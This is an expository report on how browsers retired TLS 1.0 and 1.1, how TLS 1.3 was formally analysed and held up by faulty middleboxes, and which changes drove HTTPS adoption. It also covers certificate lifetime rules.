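Browsers and websites waited for each other for reasons that had little to do with cryptography. The same kind of wait can arise wherever a product must work with other people's older products and its users can easily switch to a competitor. The parties can end it if enough of them agree to move at the same time, which the browser makers tried in 2018.

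### The browsers' joint removal

In October 2018, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Apple announced that their browsers would stop accepting TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in early 2020. By then, only 0.5% of Chrome's encrypted connections still used either version, according to *Modernizing Transport Security* (Benjamin, 2018). Mozilla knew of no problem in TLS 1.0 that needed immediate action, according to its post *Removing Old Versions of TLS* (2018), and gave sites seventeen months' notice because the change would affect so many of them.

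Google pressed sites to stop using the old versions in stages. Chrome first displayed a warning that only web developers would notice, then labelled the affected sites "Not Secure", and was due to cover them with a full-page warning in early 2020. Thompson (2020) reported to Chrome's developers in *Intent to Remove* that the share of page loads using the old versions had fallen from 0.68% in January 2019 to 0.3% a year later. Thompson expected "little to no interoperability risk" because the other browser makers were acting at the same time. A colleague who approved the plan also mentioned the value of acting together.

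Then the COVID-19 pandemic began. Firefox 74, due on 10 March 2020, shipped with the old versions disabled, but Mozilla soon reversed the change to allow access to "critical government sites sharing COVID19 information", according to its *Firefox Release Notes*. Microsoft's *Plan for change* (2020) postponed the company's own removal of the old versions on 31 March. On 3 April a developer on the Chrome mailing list pointed out that Mozilla had delayed and asked what Google would do. Thompson replied that Google had also decided to postpone.

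| Browser | Original plan | Old versions off by default | What users could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | March 2020 | 30 June 2020, after the reversal in March | Turn them back on for all sites with one button |
| Chrome | Early 2020 | July 2020 | Click past the warning until February 2022 |
| Edge (new version) | First half of 2020 | July 2020 | Restore them by company policy, until version 91 |
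| Internet Explorer 11 | First half of 2020 | 20 September 2022 | Turn them back on in the settings |

The pandemic showed one weakness of joint action. Once one browser maker delayed, any other that went ahead would again have been the only one blocking the affected sites. But they all had the same public-health reason to wait, so it is impossible to tell from the record how much they were reacting to each other.

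The three modern browsers removed the old versions after a delay of only a few months. Internet Explorer took much longer. Microsoft (2018) had included it in the original announcement, but later updates moved the date to September 2020, then to spring 2021 at the earliest, and finally to September 2022. Companies often kept Internet Explorer for old internal systems, which probably explains the extra time. Even then, seventeen months after the IETF had banned both old versions, Microsoft stressed that it was "not deprecating" them but only turning them off by default.

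Chrome took three years and four months from the announcement to remove two versions that half a percent of its connections used. Acting together allowed the browsers to finish the removal, though not quickly. By February 2022, Chrome could not reach websites that supported nothing newer than TLS 1.1, so their operators had a strong reason to upgrade. A browser that dropped the old versions no longer lost users to its main rivals, because they had dropped them too.

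### Which versions remain in 2026

By mid-2026 hardly any popular website depended on the banned versions. Security researcher Helme (2026) regularly surveys the million most popular sites, and 819,002 of them responded on 13 June. The table shows the version each site selected when Helme's software connected. The percentages are based on sites where the software recorded a version.

| Version chosen | June 2022 | June 2026 |
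|---|---|---|
| TLS 1.3 | 378,162 (67.7%) | 576,464 (89.1%) |
| TLS 1.2 | 180,121 (32.2%) | 70,395 (10.9%) |
| TLS 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| TLS 1.0 | 512 (0.09%) | 106 (0.02%) |

The 70,395 sites in the second row help explain why the IETF has frozen TLS 1.2 rather than banned it. About one in nine popular sites still chose TLS 1.2 when a client offered a better version, and most of those sites would probably become unreachable if browsers refused it now.

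Helme concludes that the back of the old-version problem "is finally broken", which is true of sites that need an old version. The survey cannot show how many sites still accept one, because it records only the version chosen for a single connection. A server that prefers TLS 1.3 but would also accept TLS 1.0 counts as a TLS 1.3 site.

Many servers may still accept old versions of TLS by default. Cloudflare, which handles encrypted connections for a large share of websites, still accepted TLS 1.0 by default in August 2026, more than five years after the ban. Cloudflare's customer documentation page *TLS protocols* says this default applies to all customers who use certificate-based encryption. Customers who want to refuse the old versions have to choose a higher minimum, as Cloudflare's *Minimum TLS Version* explains.

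The default is deliberate. Cloudflare generally recommends TLS 1.3, but advises customers to consider allowing TLS 1.0 or 1.1 on sites with a broad range of visitors, particularly sites that do not handle transactions. This is reasonable for a public information page. Somebody with a ten-year-old phone can still read the page over a weakly encrypted connection, which is better than an unencrypted one. Visitors with current browsers lose little, because those browsers no longer support TLS 1.0 and an attacker cannot force them to use it.

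Moriarty and Farrell argue against keeping old versions because of the risk from future attacks. Known attacks on TLS 1.0 have workarounds, but developers may no longer maintain the old code when someone finds a new attack, so a fix may never arrive. Each extra version also gives administrators another setting to get wrong. How much this matters depends on whether anyone finds another serious flaw in TLS 1.0. The people most exposed would be those with the oldest devices, whom the default is meant to help.

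## Why was TLS 1.3 analysed before release, and did that help?

Most researchers studied earlier versions of SSL and TLS only after their release. For TLS 1.3, the IETF's working group published drafts for academics to attack and changed the text when researchers found problems. This helped. Researchers found a way to impersonate users in a planned feature while it was still easy to fix, and most of the weaknesses reported since 2018 are in areas the proofs did not cover. But the analysis accounts for only part of the improvement, because the group had removed the worst features of TLS before the first proofs about a draft appeared. The longest delay came from faulty network equipment, which no proof had covered.

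### From patching to checking first

In a chapter that builds on her 2016 paper with Kenneth Paterson, Van der Merwe calls the old process "design-release-break-patch" and the new one "design-break-fix-release". Fixing a flaw before release takes little more than a rewrite, because nobody relies on the protocol yet.

The IETF could hardly have worked this way on TLS 1.2, because the methods weren't ready. A proof published in 2008, the year TLS 1.2 came out, covered only key exchange without authentication. A 2010 proof left out the encryption of the last handshake messages and assumed a stronger form of RSA encryption than TLS used.

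The design of TLS was part of the difficulty. A standard proof of key exchange shows that an attacker cannot tell the finished key from a random string. TLS 1.2 used that key to encrypt the last messages of the handshake, whose format is public, so an attacker could test a candidate key by checking whether it decrypted those messages into the expected format. The usual proof therefore failed, even if the protocol was safe in practice. In 2012 Jager and colleagues avoided this problem with a new definition of security made to fit TLS, and other teams extended the work to more kinds of handshake.

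Software for checking protocols improved too. The miTLS project released an implementation of TLS in 2013 with security proofs about its source code, and later discovered the Triple Handshake and FREAK attacks. Automated tools such as Tamarin and ProVerif let researchers adapt an existing model when a protocol changed, which mattered because TLS 1.3 went through 29 drafts.

By 2014 many academics also knew TLS well, largely because so much had gone wrong with it. Van der Merwe dates the surge of interest to the renegotiation flaw of 2009 and the BEAST and CRIME attacks of 2011 and 2012. She thinks the rewards for researchers stayed much the same, since leading conferences accepted papers on drafts just as they had on attacks. But most of the new papers reported that the design was sound, and the working group wanted to read them in time to act on them.

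The group had its own reason to redesign TLS, which needed to get faster after Google published a rival design in 2013 that could send data without first waiting for a reply from the server. The redesign was also a chance to remove weak features.

### What changed between the first draft and the last

The first draft of TLS 1.3 appeared on 17 April 2014. The sources for the main changes below are van der Merwe and *Tracking the deployment of TLS 1.3 on the Web* (Holz, Hiller and colleagues, 2020).

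| Draft | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| First few drafts | From April 2014 | Removed compression, RSA key transport, CBC and RC4; made fresh Diffie-Hellman keys and modern encryption compulsory; cut the handshake to one round trip |
| By 05 | March 2015 | Removed renegotiation; tied the keys to a hash of the handshake |
| 07 | July 2015 | Adopted a new cryptographic core; let returning clients send data at once |
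| 08 and 09 | August to October 2015 | Removed MD5 signatures; deprecated SHA-1 signatures |
| 11 | December 2015 | Let servers ask for a client's certificate after the handshake |
| 16 | September 2016 | Moved the version number to an extension |
| 22 | November 2017 | Disguised the handshake as TLS 1.2 |

Requiring Diffie-Hellman gave every connection that uses certificates forward secrecy, so someone who later steals a server's private key cannot decrypt traffic recorded earlier. Some banks opposed this change because they used their servers' private keys to decrypt their own recorded traffic. Rescorla, the editor of the standard, also notes that the redesigned method of deriving keys makes cryptographers' analysis easier. The group was now choosing designs partly because cryptographers could prove properties of them.

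The new core came from OPTLS, a protocol designed and analysed by the cryptographers Hugo Krawczyk and Hoeteck Wee. They had assumed that a server's certificate would contain a long-term Diffie-Hellman key, which real certificates hardly ever do. The group first adapted the design by having the server sign a long-term Diffie-Hellman key with its ordinary key. But an attacker who managed to sign as the server just once could then forge a credential and impersonate the server for a long time. The server now signs every handshake instead, which is slower. Krawczyk and Wee's proof was therefore for a simpler protocol than the one the web could use.

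The most controversial part of the standard was 0-RTT ("zero round-trip time"), which lets returning clients send data immediately. An attacker who records this data can send it again, and a careless server might then process a purchase twice. The group kept the feature but forbade applications from using it until they had defined which requests were safe to repeat. Everyone understood the risk, so more analysis would not have settled how much safety to give up for speed.

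At workshops beginning with "TLS Ready or Not?" in February 2016, academics presented results and suggested simplifications to the working group. According to the IETF's log of Rescorla's drafts, the group's chairs then announced in November 2016 that they would hold the document back until the end of January 2017 to allow time for cryptographic review.

### What the proofs covered

One of the two main methods was symbolic analysis, in which researchers write the protocol as a set of rules and assume that only someone with the right key can decrypt a message. The attacker controls the network and can copy, block, alter or combine messages. Software then searches for any sequence of moves that breaks a stated security property, across an unlimited number of connections. Cremers and colleagues did this with Tamarin, and a consortium called CELLOS used ProVerif. The method is good at finding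 unexpected interactions between features, but it cannot detect a weakness in the encryption itself.

In a computational analysis, messages are strings of bits and the attacker is a program with limited running time. The researcher proves that anyone who could break the protocol could also solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible, such as computing g^(ab) from g^a and g^b. Dowling, Kohlweiss, Li and their respective colleagues took this approach. Bhargavan and colleagues combined both methods, and Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues verified working code.

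| Draft | Team | Method | What they examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 05, then 10 | Dowling and colleagues | Computational | Whether the handshake's keys were safe to use for data | They were |
| 05 | Kohlweiss and colleagues | Computational | The protocol's security guarantees | They held; separating the handshake from data encryption helped the proof |
| 10 | Cremers and colleagues | Symbolic (Tamarin) | Key exchange and authentication, with several handshake types combined | Secure, but a planned feature allowed impersonation |
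| 10 | Li and colleagues | Computational | Several handshake types combined | Secure |
| 11 | CELLOS | Symbolic (ProVerif) | The initial handshake | Secure |
| 18 | Bhargavan and colleagues | Symbolic (ProVerif) and computational (CryptoVerif) | The main security properties, including resistance to downgrades | They held, but an attacker could replay an authenticated client's early data |
| 19 | Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues | Verified code | Encryption of the data itself | A working, verified implementation |
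| 21 | Cremers and colleagues | Symbolic (Tamarin) | The main security properties in the different handshake types | Most held; late client authentication behaved unexpectedly |

The most useful discovery concerned requests for a client's certificate after the handshake. The working group planned to allow these because a server may want to identify a user only when that user opens a protected page. Cremers and colleagues added the feature to their model of draft 10 before it was in any official draft. Using Tamarin, they found that the feature, combined with resumed sessions, would let an attacker pose as the client. They told the working group, and draft 11 introduced the feature with a fix.

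Draft 11 of TLS 1.3 came out ten weeks after draft 10. The comparable renegotiation flaw had been in SSL and TLS for thirteen years before anyone reported it.

Li and colleagues analysed the same draft without finding the problem, presumably because the feature was not yet in the text. A proof about a protocol does not cover features added later, which matters for a standard designed to be extended.

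The two later findings led to warnings instead of redesigns. The draft gained explicit warnings about the replay scenario after Bhargavan and colleagues described it. The second study by Cremers and colleagues showed that client and server could disagree about whether late authentication had succeeded. The published standard leaves applications to confirm that it did.

### How old equipment held up the release

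None of these analyses would have revealed the problem that delayed TLS 1.3 most, which was firewalls cutting off connections. Formal models allow the attacker to block any message, so a firewall that cuts off a connection breaks no secrecy or authentication property, even though it stops the user from reaching the website.

The first obstacle to deploying TLS 1.3 was faulty servers. A client used to announce the newest version it supported, and an older server was supposed to answer with the newest version it knew. Sullivan, in *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet*, a Cloudflare post from December 2017, explains that many servers disconnected instead. In several scans the failure rate was over 3%. Browser makers did not want to go back to retrying with older versions, a practice that the POODLE attack had exploited.

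David Benjamin of Google proposed a way round this, which the group adopted in draft 16. The client states in the old field that it uses TLS 1.2, and uses an extension to list the versions it supports. Older servers ignore the extension and use TLS 1.2.

Middleboxes were the next obstacle. These devices sit between client and server, and many of them inspect the handshake. When Firefox and Chrome tried TLS 1.3 on some of their users in February 2017, far more connections failed than anyone had expected. Sullivan reports these success rates:

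| Trial | TLS 1.2 | TLS 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox to Cloudflare, draft 18 | 97.8% | 96.1% |
| Chrome to Gmail, draft 18 | 98.3% | 92.3% |
| Chrome, with disguised handshake | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| Firefox, with disguised handshake | 98.42% | 98.37% |

Some middleboxes expected fields that had been in every version since SSL 3 but that TLS 1.3 had removed as useless. Kyle Nekritz of Facebook suggested putting them back, with no function in the protocol itself. From draft 22, a TLS 1.3 handshake looks to a middlebox like a resumed TLS 1.2 session, in which the server would not normally send a certificate. The change did not affect the encryption. Cloudflare later reported that, after this change, Chrome 65 and Firefox 60 could turn on TLS 1.3 for everyone.

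Sullivan is reluctant to put all the blame on the manufacturers. Their developers had tested against the traffic they saw, which had looked much the same for twenty years. A bug in how a device handles future versions causes no failures until such a version exists, so its makers have no way of noticing it. Protocol designers call it ossification when software comes to treat a flexible part of a protocol as fixed because nobody ever varies it.

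According to the log, the chairs paused the working group's final call for comments on 20 July 2017 to investigate the failed connections, and resumed it on 12 January 2018, just under six months later. The group first sent the document to the steering group in April 2017 and sent it again in February 2018, nine and a half months later, but some of that time went on other revisions. Six months is therefore the better estimate of the delay, or about a ninth of the four years and four months between the first draft and publication.

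According to the same log, the pause for cryptographic review was scheduled to last only about ten weeks. That understates the work, because researchers had already been analysing drafts for nearly two years while editing continued. The short pause still suggests that checking the design added little to the time spent writing the standard, and that making it work with the existing internet added more.

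The six months may not have delayed real use. If the standard had been published in 2017 without the changes that made TLS 1.3 look like TLS 1.2, browsers could not have safely turned the protocol on.

To stop the same thing happening again, Benjamin also devised GREASE, which the IETF later published. Software that uses GREASE adds random, meaningless values to the lists of ciphers, extensions and versions it offers. Servers are supposed to ignore these values, so a faulty server that rejects them fails while its developers are still testing it, instead of years later when a new version appears. The idea is to keep using every part of the protocol that may need to change.

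GREASE was designed for servers, so it does less about middleboxes, and it only tests reactions to values that have no assigned meaning. In December 2017 Benjamin reported that some printers were rejecting TLS 1.3 because their software library, BSAFE, had already used extension number 40 for an experiment, and TLS 1.3 had chosen the same number for its key exchange. According to Holz and colleagues, the group fixed the clash in draft 23, eighteen days after the trials had revealed it.

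### Weaknesses found since 2018

A fair test of the new process is whether later weaknesses fell within the proofs' assumptions. The table lists the main examples from the revised standard and the working group's discussions.

| Weakness | Date | What TLS 1.3 or its proofs had assumed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Selfie": an attacker reflects a device's messages so that it connects to itself | Reported 2019 | One client and one server hold each pre-shared key | Guidance on using such keys |
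| Confusion over who owns a bare key or self-signed certificate | Reported 2024 | The certificate identifies its owner | Warning and suggested checks in RFC 9846 |
| Reused key-exchange values, which can undo forward secrecy | Banned 2026 | Each connection uses fresh values | Ban in RFC 9846 |
| Proof of a server's software, built into the handshake | Reported by early 2026 | No such extension existed | Advice to send the proof after the handshake |

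A pre-shared key is a secret that two devices hold in advance and can use instead of certificates. It is more common in industrial and household equipment than on websites.

All four cases violated an assumption of the proofs without showing an error in the proofs themselves. None lets an attacker read the traffic from an ordinary visit to a website whose certificate names it correctly and whose server uses fresh keys. This is reassuring about the proofs but less so about the assumptions, because a device owner who shares one secret among ten sensors probably doesn't know that the proofs assume otherwise.

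A standard can leave a security assumption unenforced for years, as TLS 1.3 did with key-exchange values. The 2018 standard allowed them to be reused, although forward secrecy depended on erasing them. Sandy (2026) notes in *Re: AUTH48*, a query from the RFC Editor's staff, that the group merged a ban on reuse on 9 April 2026. The steering group had approved the revised text eight months earlier.

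The 2018 text also left it unclear which hash function applied in one kind of resumed handshake. People who build a formal model have to resolve such ambiguities, so they can prove that one sensible reading is secure without noticing that other readers may choose a different one.

So far, TLS 1.3 has done much better than its predecessors. TLS 1.2 was fifteen months old when the renegotiation flaw became public, and TLS 1.0 was three years old when a public warning about its encryption appeared. TLS 1.3 has been out for more than eight years without a comparable flaw in its main handshake. That isn't conclusive, since the BEAST attack on TLS 1.0 came nine and a half years after the warning.

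It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from the proofs. Most of the serious attacks on earlier versions exploited RSA key transport, CBC, RC4 or compression, and the group dropped these features because of those attacks. Removing them would have brought much of the same benefit without any proofs. Formal analysis contributed most clearly by catching the impersonation flaw and by giving the group enough confidence to replace the core of the protocol. New designs bring new mistakes, and without the analysis users would probably have discovered them after release.

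### Who decides what needs a proof now?

Since 2018, the difficulty has moved to extensions. The working group now has a Formal Analysis Triage Team (FATT), a panel of specialists who advise on whether a proposed change needs formal analysis. This uses scarce experts sensibly, but it depends on someone referring the right documents to them.

A dispute in 2026 tested the arrangement. *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2025) proposed letting TLS use ML-KEM on its own. ML-KEM is a key exchange designed to resist quantum computers. Many connections already used a hybrid, which combines ML-KEM with an older elliptic-curve method so that an attacker has to break both. Opponents thought it reckless to give up the older method while ML-KEM was fairly new. By one participant's count, about 25 people opposed the draft in a working-group call and about 21 supported it.

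After months of argument and several appeals, Nadim Kobeissi carried out a symbolic analysis of both options. In *Re: FATT Chance*, a message to the group's mailing list, Sardar (2026) endorses a colleague's summary of the results. Key exchange with ML-KEM is secure in the model, and the hybrid stays secure unless both of its parts fail. If the key exchange fails, authentication fails too.

The analysis made the consequences clearer, but the real disagreement was about how likely ML-KEM is to fail. A symbolic proof could not settle that, because it takes the strength of each ingredient as given. The same colleague objected that the comparison assumed an attacker without a quantum computer. An attacker with one would break the elliptic-curve part anyway, leaving the hybrid to depend on ML-KEM alone. Supporters of the hybrid can reply that it protects people if somebody finds an ordinary mathematical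 attack on ML-KEM before attackers have quantum computers.

Sardar also complained that he had to write a whole draft just to argue that the proposal deserved FATT review, and that others then asked him to justify why formal analysis was needed at all. He thought the triage team should answer those questions. If volunteers have to argue for a review before the experts look at a document, some documents will go through unexamined.

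The number of documents makes this worse. In his 2025 talk *The Anatomy of a Dysfunctional Standards Body*, Gutmann counts 60 RFCs on TLS and 32 more in draft, nearly two thousand pages in all. He argues that web companies have captured the working group. He says that important decisions happen at meetings that cost a small firm about 10,000 Australian dollars per person to attend, and that makers of industrial equipment have given up taking part. When someone asked on the mailing list whether any members worked on such equipment, nobody answered in two weeks.

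In 2016 he first posted his own proposal, a set of safe settings for TLS 1.2 in devices that stay in service for ten or twenty years. He says that the group asked him to wait until TLS 1.3 was finished, and that the IETF later rejected the proposal because it had frozen TLS 1.2, although the proposal was supposed to be exempt from the freeze.

Gutmann is a party to that dispute, and silence on a mailing list is weak evidence. But Holz and colleagues, who are not part of the dispute, also found that a handful of very large companies drove the development of TLS 1.3. This helped, because only companies that controlled both browsers and busy websites could have measured the middlebox failures and tested a remedy within months. The dominance of these companies may also have affected which uses of TLS got the most scrutiny. The Selfie attack and the confusion over bare keys both concern connections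 without ordinary web certificates, which matter much more to makers of sensors and industrial controllers than to a browser company.

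## What made the web adopt stronger encryption faster?

Most website owners started using encryption once somebody else did the work for them. A free service began issuing certificates automatically, and large hosting companies switched encryption on for their customers. The evidence is clearest for changes like these. Browser warnings and government mandates may also have helped, but encryption was already spreading when they arrived, and the main studies do not separate their effects.

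HTTPS is HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to request web pages, running over TLS. The IETF published a specification for it in 2000. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports that in February 2017, 54 of 100 very popular non-Google sites worked over HTTPS, but only 44 used it by default, which means they redirected visitors from plain HTTP to HTTPS. On a list of about a million sites, 10% used it by default.

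By then most desktop browsing already took place over HTTPS, because people spend much of their time on a few large sites. The exact share depends on how one counts. Felt and colleagues give the example of two people who read the same nine unencrypted search results. One opens each result in a new tab, so 10% of her page loads use HTTPS. The other returns to Google's encrypted results page between results, so his share is 50%.

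### Why sites stayed unencrypted

*From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) attributes the delay in adopting stronger encryption to cost, difficulty and a lack of incentive, since all the technical pieces existed by the late 1990s.

In 2015, the five largest certificate authorities that charged for their services asked an average of $178 for a one-year certificate covering a single domain, according to *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019). A shop could easily afford that, but the owner of a hobby site might not bother. Price can't fully explain the slow adoption of encryption, though, because the authority StartCom had offered free certificates for non-commercial use since 2011, and more than half of all page loads were still unencrypted in 2015.

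Installing a certificate was also hard. The administrator had to generate a key, prove control of the domain, pay, wait, and configure the server. Even when the authority issued the certificate at once, installation often took over an hour. A 2013 study cited by Aas and colleagues found that only 45% of the certificates on HTTPS servers were correctly configured. About 13% were configured so badly that some visitors couldn't reach the site. Owners had to repeat the work every year or so, and about a fifth of certificates lapsed before anyone renewed them.

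An owner who did all this correctly saw little benefit, because eavesdropping mostly harms visitors. Switching could even break the site. Browsers block or flag unencrypted material on an encrypted page, so the images, scripts and advertisements have to come over HTTPS too. When Felt and colleagues looked at the home page of the *Washington Post*, it made 262 requests to 41 sources. Such a newspaper could not finish switching until its advertisers and other suppliers had switched.

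### Free certificates

Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority run by a nonprofit, opened to the public on 3 December 2015. Its certificates are free, and issuing them is automated on both sides. A program on the web server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt replies with a challenge, usually to place a particular file on the site. Let's Encrypt then fetches the file to confirm that the requester controls the domain. The program installs the certificate and later renews it. Certificates last 90 days, partly to encourage site owners to automate renewal.

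Automated certificate issuance needed its own security analysis. Researchers formally verified the protocol that Let's Encrypt uses, and the protocol's second version fixed the weaknesses they found. In early 2018 Franz Rosén discovered that one method of proving control of a domain relied on hosting companies to stop customers from uploading certificates for domains they did not own, which many companies failed to do. Let's Encrypt disabled that method and later replaced it.

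By January 2019, Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names. Over its first four years, the share of Chrome page loads that used HTTPS roughly doubled, to between 72% and 95%.

The number of certificates issued overstates how much encryption Let's Encrypt added. *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* (2016) found that only 54% of domains were using the certificates they had obtained. Other certificates replaced paid ones. *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (Mirian, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) followed sites in the Alexa top million, a popularity ranking, up to August 2017. Among sites below the top 10,000 that had changed certificate authority, 29% had moved to Let's Encrypt. These sites already had certificates, so the switch saved their owners money but added little new encryption to the web.

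The same data do suggest that price mattered to small sites. Among the top 10,000 sites, only 7.7% of those that changed certificate authority chose Let's Encrypt. *No domain left behind* (Aertsen, Korczyński and colleagues, 2016) likewise found that the service was reaching the cheaper end of the hosting market in its first year.

Mirian and colleagues also signed up as customers of eight hosting companies popular with smaller sites. Cloudflare and the French company OVH turned on HTTPS automatically for free. GoDaddy did not offer it with its cheapest website builder and charged extra for it on its other hosting plans. The table shows how many of the less popular sites hosted by each company supported HTTPS.

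| Host | HTTPS when they signed up | Less popular sites with HTTPS |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Free and automatic | 80.6% |
| OVH | Free and automatic | 49.2% |
| GoDaddy | Missing from the cheapest plan, extra on others | 23.8% |
| Sites that host themselves | Up to the owner | 25.4% |

These are correlations. People who care about security may be more likely to choose Cloudflare, and OVH's much lower figure shows that an automatic setting for new sites does not guarantee wide use.

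The same study found that a site's server software barely predicted whether it used HTTPS, even though Let's Encrypt's easy installer worked with only some kinds of server software. An installer only helps owners who have already decided to install a certificate, while a host that switches encryption on also reaches owners who have never thought about it.

### Card rules, mandates and warnings

The oldest requirement came from the payment-card industry, whose rules made HTTPS compulsory for financial transactions. Bucknall and colleagues write that HTTPS was mostly confined to such uses for years. The rules seem to have worked where they applied, but they let a shop encrypt its checkout page and leave the rest of its site unencrypted.

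The White House Office of Management and Budget told US federal agencies to support HTTPS on all their websites by the end of 2016. A public website called Pulse tracked their progress and showed which agencies were late. Bucknall and colleagues list the mandate among the changes that made HTTPS widespread, but they do not separate its effect from theirs. Federal sites are a small part of the web, so any large effect must have been indirect, for example through suppliers that also serve private customers.

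A mandate can also leave organisations with little reason to go beyond it. In July 2019, Holz and colleagues sorted the 100,000 most popular sites by type and checked which had adopted TLS 1.3, but they mention no rule requiring it. Government sites had the lowest adoption rate among the fifteen most common types, and the rates for finance and education sites were also low. Holz and colleagues suggest that these organisations concentrate on compliance, which may slow them down.

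Browser makers used rewards and warnings to encourage sites to adopt HTTPS. They limited some new features, including one that lets a web page work offline, to HTTPS pages. Google's search engine also ranked encrypted sites slightly higher. In early 2017 Firefox and Chrome began to warn people who were about to enter a password or card number on an unencrypted page.

Browser warnings can't explain much of the growth that Felt and colleagues measured, because their data end in February 2017. Over the previous year, the number of popular sites using HTTPS by default rose from 24 to 44 in their sample of 100, mostly before the warnings appeared. Some site owners may have switched early because they expected browsers to become stricter, but the figures don't show how many.

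The strictest warning came much later, when, as with the bans on old versions of TLS, few people would still notice it. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) announced that, as of October 2026, Chrome asks all users by default for permission before it makes an unencrypted connection. *The State of https Adoption on the Web* (Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues, 2025) found that in early 2025 only 2.4% of page loads in Firefox were unencrypted connections to public sites. Another 5.5% were unencrypted connections to addresses on local networks, such as a home router's settings page, which cannot easily get a certificate.

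### The power to reject certificates

If a browser maker stops trusting a certificate authority, people who visit websites that use the authority's certificates see a full-page warning. This gives browser makers a lot of influence over how authorities behave. They exert much of this influence through the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of authorities and browser makers that writes common rules for certificates.

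Certificate Transparency lets outsiders see which certificates the authorities issue. An authority submits each new certificate to public logs, which are built so that nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. The log returns a signed timestamp, which the authority puts in the certificate, and a browser can refuse certificates that lack one. Domain owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested. An authority can still issue a false certificate, but the logs make it hard to hide. In June 2026, Helme found these timestamps in the certificates of 657,853 sites, about 80% of the sites that responded and nearly all of those with a certificate.

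The Forum has also been shortening the maximum lifetime of certificates. It fell from 398 days to 200 on 15 March 2026, and will fall to 100 in 2027 and 47 in 2029. Someone who steals a server's private key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires. The authority can revoke the certificate sooner, but some software never checks for revocation, so a shorter lifetime limits the damage. It also makes renewal by hand impractical, because a site with 47-day certificates has to renew about eight times a year.

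Authorities adapted quickly to the new limit. Three months after it took effect, Helme found 21,966 certificates with a lifetime of exactly 199 days, making it the third most common lifetime overall and the most common at DigiCert, a large commercial authority. The only obvious reason to choose 199 days is to stay just under the cap, so this is good evidence that the rule caused the change. However, the cap didn't affect most sites. About 77% of certificates already lasted 90 days or less, mainly because Let's Encrypt and Google's authority issue them that way. Another 15% still lasted more than 200 days, though many of these may have been issued before the cap.

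Certificates are easier to change than protocol versions because they expire. A server can accept TLS 1.0 for twenty years if nobody changes its settings, but its certificate must be replaced by a known date. A new rule about certificates therefore reaches every working site within one maximum certificate lifetime. That maximum used to be a little over a year, and from 2029 it will be less than seven weeks.

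Google is about to test how fast a browser maker can act alone. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, announces a plan for Chrome to stop trusting certificate authorities' ECDSA P-256 keys, a common type, from 15 March 2027, as part of preparing for quantum computers. Affected sites have just over three months to get a new certificate from an authority that uses a different type of key, compared with the well over a year that sites had when browser makers removed TLS 1.0 and 1.1.

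### Why TLS 1.3 spread faster than TLS 1.2

Encrypted sites also adopted TLS 1.3 much faster than TLS 1.2. To measure this, Holz and colleagues scanned up to 277 million domains to see which versions servers would accept. They also analyzed records of more than 400 billion connections from research networks in North America and 11.8 million connections made by apps on volunteers' Android phones.

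TLS 1.2, published in August 2008, hardly appeared in the connection records before mid-2013 and did not reach half of connections until 2014. TLS 1.3 was already used in 19.5% of connections 15 months after publication.

Much of the difference came from how soon software supported each version. OpenSSL did not support TLS 1.2 until three and a half years after the standard was published. Chrome took five years and Firefox more than five and a half, so for most of that time ordinary users couldn't have used TLS 1.2. Firefox enabled TLS 1.3 three months before that standard was published, and OpenSSL supported it one month after publication.

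Counting from publication makes TLS 1.3's adoption look somewhat faster than it was, because Cloudflare had turned on a draft version for many of its customers in September 2016, more than three years before the 20% mark. Adoption since then has also been slow. TLS 1.3 took almost eight years to reach 89% of the popular sites in Helme's survey, while TLS 1.2 took up to nine and a half years to reach 90% of connections. Shares of sites and of connections are not directly comparable, but TLS 1.3's lead probably shrank as it spread.

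Use of TLS 1.2 rose quickly only after researchers published attacks on the older ciphers. No serious attack forced anyone to adopt TLS 1.3, and Holz and colleagues attribute its fast adoption to the concentration of the web in the hands of a few companies. The table gives five companies' shares in May 2019, with domain figures for the Alexa top million and connection figures from the North American networks.

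| Company | All TLS domains | TLS 1.3 domains | All TLS connections | TLS 1.3 connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 13.5% | 59.8% | 1.3% | 6.9% |
| Google | 5.7% | 11.3% | 22.0% | 50.0% |
| Facebook | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 3.0% | 26.8% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 0.8% | 28.6% | 0.3% |
| Microsoft Azure | 1.3% | 0.1% | 8.6% | Under 0.1% |

Cloudflare accounted for most of the domains, but Google and Facebook for most of the traffic. Unusually, Facebook controlled both its apps and its servers, so it could try each draft on its own users, under a private version number, without risk of disrupting other people's software.

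Some of the largest hosting companies were slow to adopt TLS 1.3. By November 2019, only about 4% of the popular domains on Amazon's network supported it, and fewer than 2% of those on Azure. In Denmark, support doubled in three months to 53% of encrypted domains, largely because of smaller regional hosts such as one.com. Support stayed below 5% in France and Japan, where many more hosts shared the market.

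### Which changes caused the rise?

In Firefox, the share of pages loaded over HTTPS rose from under 30% in 2014 to over 80% by the end of 2024, doubling between 2016 and 2019. Let's Encrypt, the federal deadline and the first browser warnings all arrived within about fourteen months, as that rapid growth began. Kerschbaumer and colleagues name several possible causes but do not try to determine which combination sped up adoption.

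Encryption was also spreading before any of these changes. Felt and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which the number of top-million sites with certificates grew by 23% between 2012 and 2013. Let's Encrypt therefore sped up a rise that had already begun, but nobody can say by how much without a comparable group of sites that had no access to it. Its popularity with the small sites that were most sensitive to price is persuasive but indirect evidence of its effect.

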